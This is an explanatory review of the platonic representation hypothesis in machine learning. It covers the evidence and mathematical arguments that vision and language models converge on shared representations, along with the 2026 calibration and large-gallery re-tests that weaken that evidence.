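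*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) described two extreme possibilities. Successful networks might each have unique internals (the "snowflakes" scenario), or they might all learn roughly the same representation (the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's opening line about happy families).

Their results mostly supported the Anna Karenina scenario. They stitched image networks trained with labels to networks trained without them. For one such pair, stitching raised the error by at most 3%, although CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer. An untrained network, stitched as a control, did much worse. Stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images also raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, which suggests that the network trained on more images had learned a better version of the same features.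 Huh and colleagues define their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario plus the claim that the shared representation reflects reality.

Other researchers looked for matches between individual neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, some that classify images and some that generate them. Two neurons counted as a match if their activations rose and fell together across 1,600 images and each was among the other's five closest matches. Matching neurons could be in different layers. The comparison typically found around 50 shared concepts, including object contours and the colour red. Individual neurons can be matched because, unlike the axes of the residual stream, they cannot be rotated freely.

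### Do stronger vision models resemble each other more?

The first new experiment in the 2024 paper compares vision models with each other. Huh and colleagues collected 78 models: 17 vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant, and 61 ResNets, which are an older design, including one that was untrained. They measured competence with VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, and they counted the task as solved if the model scored at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average mutual k-nearest-neighbour score within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a version of the scene collection.

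Models that solved more tasks tended to agree more about which photographs were neighbours. Huh and colleagues also converted these agreement scores into distances and drew a two-dimensional map of the models, in which the strong models cluster together and the weak ones are more scattered. They conclude that strong models are all alike, while weak models differ from one another.

This fits the first two parts of the hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't separate competence from training data. Of the 78 models, 49 were small ResNets trained with the same objective on different image collections, some of them synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on real photographs and also arrange them in an unusual way. The strong models may therefore be alike partly because they were all trained on real photographs.

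### Pictures against captions

The best-known experiment compares vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model received the images, and the language model received the captions. For a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, the vision model's activations give the ten closest photographs, and the language model's activations give the ten captions closest to the lighthouse's caption. If two of those photographs belong to two of those captions, the lighthouse's score is 2/10, or 0.2.

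The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models were vision transformers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reuses this benchmark, lists 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's activations over all tokens of a caption and used the vision model's summary token for each image. They cut off extreme values, compared the two models' layers pair by pair, and reported the highest score. The averaging mattered because the last token's activations alone showed no strong similarity.

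"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured each language model's competence by how well it predicted about 4 million tokens of web text. Similarity to the vision models increased roughly linearly with this competence. Larger and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. Among the vision models, CLIP models were the most similar to the language models, as expected, because they learn from images with captions. Their similarity fell after further training on image classification alone. The other vision models had learned from images without captions, so their similarity to language models is more interesting.

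The highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, so an image and its caption shared on average about 1.6 of their ten neighbours. This is well above the chance baseline of about 0.01, and Gröger and colleagues later found that the agreement about neighbours remains significant after calibration. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

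The trend also depends on the score used to compare models. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also requires models to agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. To check this, they built a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as they made the neighbourhoods smaller.

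This is a reasonable argument for the neighbour score, but with this score the experiment mainly supports the claim that models increasingly agree about which inputs are close together. It provides much less evidence about the overall arrangement of inputs. Choosing a new score after the first one gave a weak result also makes a positive finding more likely, although the paper reports the switch and shows results for several other scores.

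The experiment is best seen as preliminary, because all three families of language models date from 2022 or 2023 and a probe set of 1,024 pairs is small. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the similarity drops substantially when the probe set grows to millions of pairs. A later section covers this result.

### Longer captions and harder tasks

The score may be low because captions leave out most of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues tested this with a dataset of images with very detailed descriptions. They had another language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, shorten each description to various lengths, then compared the language models' activations for these captions with the vision models' activations for the images. Longer captions gave higher scores.

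This would be expected if missing information limits the similarity. But the length of a text also affects its averaged activations, whatever the text is about. A control with long but uninformative captions would help separate the two explanations.

Huh and colleagues next tested whether language models that are more similar to vision models are also better at language tasks. They added newer language models, such as LLaMA3, Gemma and Mixtral, and measured their similarity to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. They then compared this similarity with results on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and GSM8K. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, while GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems. Performance on HellaSwag rose roughly in line with similarity. The relationship was less even on GSM8K, and they compare its pattern to "emergence",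 the sudden appearance of an ability in larger models.

These correlations fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence of a direct link between similarity to a vision model and performance on common sense or maths. Larger language models with more training data tend to do better on most benchmarks. If they also become more similar to vision models, benchmark scores and similarity will rise together even if neither affects the other.

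### Is the end point reality?

The experiments so far don't directly test the fourth part of the hypothesis, because two models can agree with each other and both be wrong about the world. Huh and colleagues support this part mainly with a mathematical argument about an idealised world, which the next section covers, and with a small study of colour.

The colour study compared three sources. For language, it ran two text models on short sentences containing each of 20 colour words and measured how far apart the activations for different colours were. For vision, it sampled 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from a collection of small photographs and counted which colours occurred close together. The third source was a standard colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. The study arranged the colours from each source in three dimensions and rotated the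 arrangements to match the standard one as closely as possible.

The arrangements were roughly the same, although the language models were trained only on text. The language part of the study largely repeats earlier work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who also found that larger language models match human colour perception better. The colour result is a good example of text and images leading to the same structure, and it can be compared with an outside standard, how colours look to people. But that standard covers only one aspect of reality, and 20 colour words are a very small probe set. The vision part also used pixel counts, so it shows that the structure is present in images but not that a vision model learns it.

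### What this means for two language models

The paper's new experiments compare vision models with each other or with language models, but never compare two language models. The comparisons between vision and language models support only a weak inference about how similar language models are to each other. Suppose two language models each share two of an input's ten neighbours with the same vision model. These may be the same two neighbours or different ones, so the language models could share all ten neighbours with each other or none. If their scores against the vision model are a and b, their score against each other must be at least a + b − 1. At 0.16 each, this bound is below zero, so the language models may have no neighbours in common.

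Some direct evidence comes from a 2022 study that Huh and colleagues cite in their survey of earlier work. Luca Moschella and colleagues connected text models without training a stitching layer. They used the similarities between inputs as a common format, so the first part of a model trained in one language, such as English, could work with the second part of a model trained in another, such as French.

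More recent evidence comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), in which Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for Rosetta neurons in pairs of language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. The models had about 100 million to 30 billion weights, and the researchers ran both models in each pair on the same 10 million or so tokens of text. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's best match in the whole model. Untrained models had very few matches, and the number showed no clear trend with model size.

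In trained language models, the number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many neurons has only about 7 to 15 times as many matches. Larger language models share more neurons in total, but these make up a smaller fraction of each model. Dravid and colleagues suggest this happens because important features each get their own neuron and so recur across models, while each model mixes its less important features in its own way.

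The models converge if we measure the total number of shared neurons, which grows as the hypothesis would suggest, but not if we measure the fraction of neurons that are shared, which shrinks. Neither result contradicts the hypothesis as stated, because two models can agree on how similar any two inputs are and still spread that information differently over their neurons.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

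The first limit is that some information exists in only one kind of data. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Models cannot converge on information that one of them never receives. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information two models' inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how similar the models can become.

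Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most data in the world has features that don't translate easily. If he is right, the main experiment used a probe set that favours the hypothesis. The caption experiment supports this concern, because the score changes with the amount of detail in the text. Isola replies that scientists look for what is universal, so he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not.

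Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that have to do many tasks well. Systems built for a narrow purpose, such as predicting the shape of proteins or keeping a car in its lane, may have little in common, and each may work best with shortcuts that would be useless elsewhere. Huh and colleagues also note that robotics hasn't shown the same convergence so far, which they attribute partly to expensive, slow hardware that limits how much training data researchers can collect.

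Finally, models may be alike because the people who build them make similar choices. Researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Convergence could then reflect the habits of one research community, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. This is a serious problem for interpreting the experiments, because the language and vision models in the caption comparison were all transformers. Ruling it out would require comparing capable models that differ much more in design.

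## Why would separately trained models converge, and on what?

Huh and colleagues give three informal reasons why training might push different models towards the same representation. They also give a mathematical argument, which holds in a simplified world, about what that representation would be.

### Three pressures towards agreement

The first reason is that every task rules out some representations. Many representations would let a model tell cats from dogs, but fewer would also let it judge distance, material and weather. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They count next-word prediction as many tasks at once, since continuing a recipe takes different knowledge from continuing a proof. For models to converge this way, the remaining representations must also resemble each other, which doesn't follow from there being fewer of them. Two models would be evidence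 against the hypothesis if they did equally well on a wide range of tasks but represented their inputs differently, and stayed different as researchers added tasks.

The second reason is capacity. Two small networks may learn different approximations because neither can compute the best representation, while larger networks can get closer to it and therefore to each other. This assumes that a single best representation exists and that different training objectives share it. If each objective has its own, models with different objectives should stop becoming more alike beyond a certain size. This is plausible, because Shi and colleagues argue that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement recur reliably across independently trained models.

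The third reason is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones. This is partly because developers add penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists several theories about the rest of the bias, which is harder to explain. Huh and colleagues suggest that the bias gets stronger as models grow. It can produce convergence only if the same solutions are simple for different networks, but a function that takes few steps in one architecture may take many in another. It would be evidence against this explanation if large models with very different designs each found a simple but different solution.

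Ramidi and Scharp (2026) object in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that all three pressures explain why agreement might grow, but not why there is any at all. The mathematical argument does address this.

### From co-occurrence to a shared similarity matrix

Huh and colleagues imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. We can observe each event in several ways, for example as a photograph or as a word. Every event has exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share either.

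A contrastive learner is a model trained to tell real pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and uses the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) to judge whether the pair is real. Here is a small world with four events and 64 real pairs:

| | Snow | Skis | Sand | Surfboard |
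|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Skis | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Sand | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Surfboard | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Each row adds up to 16, so each event has a probability of 1/4. If events paired up at random, every cell would contain 64 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 4. Snow and skis occur together 6 times, or 1.5 times as often as that. The logarithm of this ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

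PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

With natural logarithms, the PMI is 0.69 for an event paired with itself, 0.41 for snow and skis or for sand and surfboard, and −1.39 for all other pairs.

1. Let p be the share of training pairs that are real. The learner meets a and b as a real pair with probability p · P(a, b), and as a random pair with probability (1 − p) · P(a) P(b).
2. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the pair is real. The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a, b) + c, where c = log [p / (1 − p)].
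3. The learner uses the dot product f(a) · f(b) as its estimate of the log odds, and its training error is lowest when the estimate is exactly right. A perfect learner therefore ends with f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.
4. Two photographs occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do two words. The PMI is therefore the same for photographs, words and the events themselves.

If three quarters of the training pairs are real, c is about 1.10 and the dot product for snow and skis is 1.50, whether the learner works with photographs or words. A learner trained with a different share of real pairs would have a different c, but centring the vectors removes this difference, so the CKA of the two learners would be 1. Huh and colleagues derive the same result for a second common training method. In this world, "a statistical model of reality" can be defined exactly, as a table of how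 much more or less often events occur together than they would by chance.

### Where the derivation fails

Even in a one-to-one world, dot products can't reproduce every PMI table. Suppose snow and skis each occur 4 times with themselves and 10 times with each other. The PMI is 0 for each with itself and 0.92 for the pair. The squared distance between their vectors is f(snow) · f(snow) + f(skis) · f(skis) − 2 f(snow) · f(skis). The constants cancel, so this comes to −1.83. A squared distance can't be negative, so no such vectors exist. Things that occur together more often than with themselves could easily produce such a table. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if every event occurs with itself often enough. They admit this condition is somewhat strict, but expect approximate versions of the result to hold without it.

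Lossy observation is a more serious problem. Suppose people write "winter" for both snow and skis. The four cells for snow and skis merge into one with 28 pairs, where chance would give 16, so the PMI of "winter" with itself is 0.56. A learner trained on words has to give both events the same vector. One trained on photographs can still separate them, because snow has a PMI of 0.69 with itself and 0.41 with skis. More training on words won't help, because the words no longer contain the distinction. Real captions are worse, since one photograph can have many captions and one caption can fit many photographs. The co-occurrence rate of two captions is then an average over many pairs of photographs, and the two PMI tables need not match. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly requires one-to-one observation.

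Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) also list practical objections in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. A PMI table for real data would cover billions of data points, while models use vectors of at most about 4,096 numbers. Vectors this short can reproduce the table only if it is highly redundant, and Bangachev et al. know of no evidence that it is. Contrastive models such as CLIP also learn a scaling factor, which changes the best solution so that the dot products no longer equal the PMI. Finally, it isn't clear that the argument applies to language models at all, because they learn to predict the next token rather than to tell real pairs from random ones.

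### What identical predictions imply

A different result does cover language models. A model turns a text x into a final vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each token y. The token's logit is the dot product f(x) · g(y). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models give every token the same probability after every text, and their final vectors have the same number of entries, M, then one fixed invertible matrix A converts the first model's final vector into the second's for every text. Statisticians call a representation identifiable when predictions determine it in this way.

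The proof is short. Take the ratio of the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa". The softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

[g(mat) − g(sofa)] · f(x)

If the models make the same predictions, this number is the same in both. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation about the final vector, and M independent equations determine all M of its numbers, so we can compute either model's vector from the other's. The only special requirement is a vocabulary varied enough to supply M independent pairs. This is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the final vectors of its smallest version have 768 numbers.

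The theorem is weaker than the platonic hypothesis because the matrix A can stretch as well as rotate. If we double the first number in every text's vector and halve the first number in every token's vector, the logits stay the same but the distances between texts change. Two models with identical predictions must therefore have a mean CCA of 1, but their CKA can be lower, and a text can have different nearest neighbours in each. The theorem also covers only the final vectors, and it doesn't explain why two models would make the same predictions.

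Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using SVCCA. As they expected, the final layers were more alike across models than three earlier layers were. The four versions don't make identical predictions, so this is not a strict test of the theorem, but it suggests that the theorem's conclusion holds approximately. In a smaller experiment with image networks, similarity increased with the amount of training data and the width of the network, as the capacity hypothesis also predicts.

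But nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing two image classifiers. The first represents each class by an arrow from a central point and places each image close to the arrow for its class. The second uses the same arrows but assigns them to the classes in a different order. Making the arrows longer makes both classifiers more confident, so their predictions become almost the same even though their arrangements of the images remain different. As the arrows grew from length 3 to length 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the predictions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity between the representations, measured by mean CCA, never rose above 0.001.

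This happens because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely answers. If two classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 99.99% for an image, it hardly affects the divergence if one ranks "dog" above "spaceship" and the other does the reverse. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on the ratios between such small probabilities. The same problem may often arise in language models, since only a few tokens are plausible at many points in a text.

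Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained a classifier several times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using a representation with only two numbers per image. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test error, but their mean CCA was 0.55. This example shows that equally good models can have different representations. It doesn't show that models with nearly equal predictions can, because the two runs' predictions still differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Having only two numbers also forces the classes into a ring, and the effect may be weaker in wider representations.

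Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, which takes unlikely answers into account. If two models are within ε on this distance and their final representations are vectors of M numbers, the dissimilarity of those representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. For vectors of 768 numbers, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and even the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply. The distance still seems useful, because on an artificial task wider networks were closer together on it and had more similar representations. A related paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), seeks a bound based on the distance between the models' logits. Overall, good performance alone is a weak reason to expect convergence. The case is stronger if models also agree about the relative probabilities of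 answers that neither would give.

### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues propose another candidate for what models converge on, which doesn't depend on how the models were trained. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model's vector for an object is approximately a sum of vectors for the object's attributes. In their notation,

f(X) = A(Z ∘ M) + noise

Here Z is a list of zeros and ones that shows which attributes the object X has, and it is the same for every model. M is now a list of the weights a model gives each attribute, rather than a vector length, and ∘ multiplies Z and M entry by entry. The matrix A contains the direction the model uses for each attribute. M and A differ between models.

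Suppose a dog and a cat both have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet", while a jellyfish has "animal" and "lives in the sea". If the attributes' directions are perpendicular and every weight is 1, the dot product is 3 for dog and cat and 1 for dog and jellyfish. Another model would use different directions and weights, but as long as the directions are close to perpendicular and the weights don't vary too much, objects that share many attributes will be close together in both models. For objects that share few attributes, the dot product depends more on each model's particular directions and weights. This would explain why models match better on close neighbours than on the overall arrangement.

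They tested the idea on 30 representations from language, text embedding, vision and image-text models with up to 4 billion weights. They used the features that sparse autoencoders found in each representation as estimates of the attributes. Models usually shared more neighbours when compared by these features than by their original activations, especially if they were trained on different kinds of data. Agreement between language models and text embedding models also fell as words became rarer, roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency. The error of an average grows in the same way as the number of samples falls.

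This account fits the data well and, unlike the PMI argument, applies to language models. But it assumes that all models pick up the same attributes and doesn't explain why they should. The autoencoders are also imperfect, and when the comparison used 100 neighbours instead of 10, their features made the models look less alike. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to the agreement being local.

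### Shared data and shared designs

The main rival explanation is that models are similar because their developers use much of the same internet text, the same architectures and similar training methods. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this by varying how much two models' datasets and tasks overlapped. Similarity increased with each kind of overlap, and combining the two had the strongest effect. The effect of task overlap also supports the multitask hypothesis, so the experiment is evidence for both explanations.

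Overlap in training data is hard to remove from models that people use. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models at the current scale cannot have completely independent training data, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure remains an open question. Bangachev and colleagues found that two models tend to agree more if both learned from a lot of data, which they attribute to lower noise, but very large collections of internet text probably also have more pages in common. In their word-frequency experiment, Bangachev and colleagues left out pairs of language models from the same family, because such models learn from similar data and developers often train the smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones.

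Architecture could also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from the design of transformers. But raw CKA can be high by chance and is sensitive to a few extreme activations. Using a different measure, Dravid and colleagues found very few matching neurons in untrained models. The CKA figures are therefore weak evidence of how much of the agreement between trained models comes from their architecture.

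Shared data and design could account for most of the agreement between two language models, so we need a deeper explanation only if the agreement persists after researchers control for them. Shared data is a weaker explanation when one of the models is a vision model, but photographs and text are still indirectly related because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. A cleaner test would be to train models on separate data from one artificial world, then change how events in that world occur together and see whether the models' agreement changes accordingly.

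### What "reality" could mean

Several critics accept that models agree but deny that they are converging on reality. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics concerns only relations, since the similarity matrices record how items relate to one another and the derivation ends in a statistic about which data occur together. It proposes instead, based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, that the shared structure reflects how people currently use words and images. If so, models trained on text from different centuries should converge on different structures.

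Landau and Keren (2026) raise another objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, drawing on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an activation appears whenever a model receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a badly lit horse. The activation could represent dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses, or just a pattern of light that both produce. Correlation alone can't settle which, and a similarity score between two models only shows that both have the same correlations. Landau and Keren think settling it requires looking at the activation's function, meaning how later parts of the model use it and how this contributes to success or failure at a task.

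Ramidi and Scharp argue that shared structure need not be about anything fundamental, or even about anything that exists. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" both lie close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons. Words such as "hot" partly describe how people perceive things, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but reject the claim that it captures the fundamental level of reality. They take no position on whether the structure is growing, accurate, or becoming more accurate. They think models share it because things occur together in people's experience, and people then produce texts and images with the same patterns.

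The best reply defends a more modest claim, which the 2024 paper already allows for. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues say that an "event" can be just a label linking different observations, and that the joint distribution of these labels could itself be the platonic reality. On this reading, the mathematics is meant to describe relations, and stories about dragons are data like anything else. The hypothesis still makes a substantial claim, that what models share comes from whatever produced the data and not from the models. Cameras and writers distort the world in different ways, so a pattern that appears in both photographs and text is unlikely to be an artefact of lenses or grammar. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that if networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, studying them may ultimately mean studying the processes that generated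 it.

Accepting this reply means giving up any claim about fundamental reality, and it still doesn't solve Fodor's problem, because that would require evidence about how models use their activations. It also doesn't settle whether the shared patterns are features of the world or of how people see it, since people selected or produced nearly all the data. Models trained on recordings that nobody chose or described, such as the output of automatic sensors, would be a better test of this.

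## Has the evidence for convergence held up?

Three groups re-tested the platonic representation hypothesis in 2026. Each re-examined its best-known result, that better language models are more similar to vision models in which of 1,024 captioned pictures they represent as neighbours. Together, the re-tests suggest that this similarity is real but much weaker than the similarity between two models of the same kind. The groups disagree about how detailed the similarity is and whether it still grows as language models improve.

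### What calibration removes

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment on all 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. The widest model has vectors of 8,192 numbers, eight times the number of inputs, so chance alone can produce a high CKA. They therefore calibrated every score, accounting for the search for the best pair of layers.

They then computed how strongly each score correlates with the language model's rank in capability:

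| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects its bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes figures cover only the 48 combinations that include a DINOv2 vision model.)

Every score seems to support the hypothesis before calibration, but only the neighbour scores keep their trend afterwards. The calibrated CKA scores still show a correlation of 0.45, but Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise in them, and the trend vanishes completely for the bias-corrected version. Calibration changes the neighbour scores less because their chance baseline is low at any width.

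These correlations measure whether scores rise, not how high they are. All 204 combinations scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the overall arrangements do have something in common. Calibration removes most of the evidence that they become more alike as language models improve, but that result depends on the correction for searching over layers, which Shi and colleagues think can erase a real trend.

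### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues propose a replacement, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not necessarily on how far apart they are. For example, two models might agree on which ten captions are closest to a caption about a lighthouse, even if one puts all ten at about the same distance and the other puts two very close and eight much further away.

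The evidence about distances comes from RBF CKA, a version of CKA in which σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. At the smallest σ tested, 0.1, most combinations were indistinguishable from chance. At larger values the similarity was significant, but it no longer increased with capability. The paper concludes that models share neighbours but not the exact distances to them.

The test at σ = 0.1 is weak evidence for this. Raw scores were close to 1, as we would expect if the setting is so narrow that each input counts as similar only to itself. In that case, every model has nearly the same similarity matrix and shuffling the inputs hardly changes the score, so the test could easily miss agreement about distances.

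Gröger and colleagues say that their Aristotelian hypothesis refines the platonic one and does not refute it. If two models arranged all inputs identically, every input would have the same neighbours in both, so full convergence implies shared neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, so the Aristotelian hypothesis is the weaker claim. The logic is correct, but Huh and colleagues proposed that the whole similarity matrix converges, and the re-test removes much of the evidence for that. Gröger and colleagues don't explain why neighbours would converge when the overall arrangement does not. One possible explanation is the account by Bangachev and colleagues, in which models share the attributes of objects but weight them differently.

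### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

An input's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the dataset. A set of 1,024 pictures may include only a few cars, so any two reasonable models will give a car the same neighbours. In a set of millions, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model are captions that name the same make. The two models' neighbours then no longer match, even though both sets are sensible.

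In *Back Into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros tested how much this matters. Efros is the critic who told Quanta Magazine that the original pictures and captions were too well matched. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but enlarged the gallery, the collection they searched for each query's neighbours in each model. They expanded it first to a million pairs from Wikipedia, then to 15 million from LAION, a dataset of web images with accompanying text. They removed duplicates first, because two copies of a picture with the same caption would match trivially.

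For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with the original gallery to 0.008 with 15 million pairs. At k = 1, which compares only the single closest item, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million at k = 10. But most of the remaining matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

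The score stayed stable when k was set to 1% of the gallery's size, or 150,000 neighbours for 15 million pairs. We should expect this, because small and large random samples from the same source give roughly the same score for an input's nearest 1%. The fall in the score at fixed k is more informative, because it shows that the two models' agreement doesn't extend to much closer neighbours.

The neighbour score might fall in large galleries for any two models, so the team ran the same test on pairs of models that work with the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the closest caption for 59% to 62% of queries at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the closest picture for 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which are trained differently, agreed less often, but their agreement fell much less in large galleries than that of a vision model and a language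 model. At k = 1, agreement fell by at most a factor of two between models of the same kind of data, compared with a factor of about 50 between vision and language models.

This control shows that the score alone doesn't explain the fall. It doesn't show that vision and language models organise the same information differently, because the two language models read identical captions. If a caption leaves out the car's angle, neither language model can use it, so the omission doesn't lower their agreement with each other. It does lower their agreement with a vision model, which can see the angle.

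The team tried to rule this out by having Gemini, Google's model, write new captions of about 480 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. The new captions raised scores overall, but scores still fell as the gallery grew. The same drop appeared when the team chose new layers for each gallery size, and when it used other models in place of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA.

### How local is local?

Koepke and colleagues use these results to reinterpret the Aristotelian finding. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the gallery, and the nearest 1% of a large collection roughly corresponds to a broad category, such as cars or churches. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration is coarse. They argue that it is the same overlap that CKA measures, scored differently.

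A further test supports them. With a gallery of a million and k = 10 nearest neighbors, stronger language models no longer agreed with DINOv2 more than weaker ones did. When the team set k to 1% of the gallery, the trend returned. So the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, and that Gröger and colleagues confirmed, concerns agreement about the nearest 1% of the gallery.

The measurements are compatible, and part of this dispute is about what counts as local. The nearest 1% is a small part of the whole set, but it is far more than the closest ten items in a million. Within the original set, Gröger and colleagues found that the trend was clearest for the nearest 1% and levelled off for the larger models at 10%. Koepke and colleagues found that it disappeared for the nearest thousandth of a percent. As language models improve, agreement therefore seems to increase at an intermediate scale.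 But if the Aristotelian hypothesis means that models converge on an input's closest neighbours however large the collection, these results count against it.

### Newer language models

The original language models were from 2024 or earlier, so Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer models. They collected 19 models that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 others, the newest of which (such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B) are from 2025. They went back to the original 1,024 pairs and k = 10. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line to the 19 original models that predicts a model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then used the line to predict the agreement of the other 36.

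The table shows how accurate the line's predictions were, measured by R². A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line did no better than guessing the group's average every time, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Benchmark | Original 19 models | Other 36 models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
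| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, newer models performed much better than older ones but did not agree more with DINOv2. The team calls this saturation. Models without extra training to follow instructions or to reason did not follow the trend either, so a shift away from vision caused by such training does not seem to fully explain the result. Calibrated CKA and RSA did not continue the trend on any of the six benchmarks.

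A negative R² means that the old line doesn't fit the newer models, but capability and agreement could still be related, since a relationship that flattens out would also produce a negative R². The comparison also used only four sizes of DINOv2 on the vision side, and a fixed vision model may itself limit how high agreement can go. Huh and colleagues expected agreement to grow as both vision and language models improve, but nobody has yet repeated this check with better models of both kinds.

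### Cleaner captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent re-test, suggests that the captions hid the trend. It compares 21 language models, old and new, with the vision model DINOv3 on several sets of captioned pictures, again with 1,024 pairs and k = 10. Wikipedia captions are often short and describe little of what a picture shows, while DOCCI captions are long descriptions that people wrote to record visual detail. One describes a teddy bear's hat and tattered bow, the ping-pong paddle beside the bear and the shadows on the wall.

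With DOCCI captions, agreement with DINOv3 correlated with MMLU scores at 0.66 and with ARC scores at 0.73, and calibration changed neither figure. The correlation with MMLU was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.26 for CC3M's short machine-written captions, and the CC3M result is not statistically significant.

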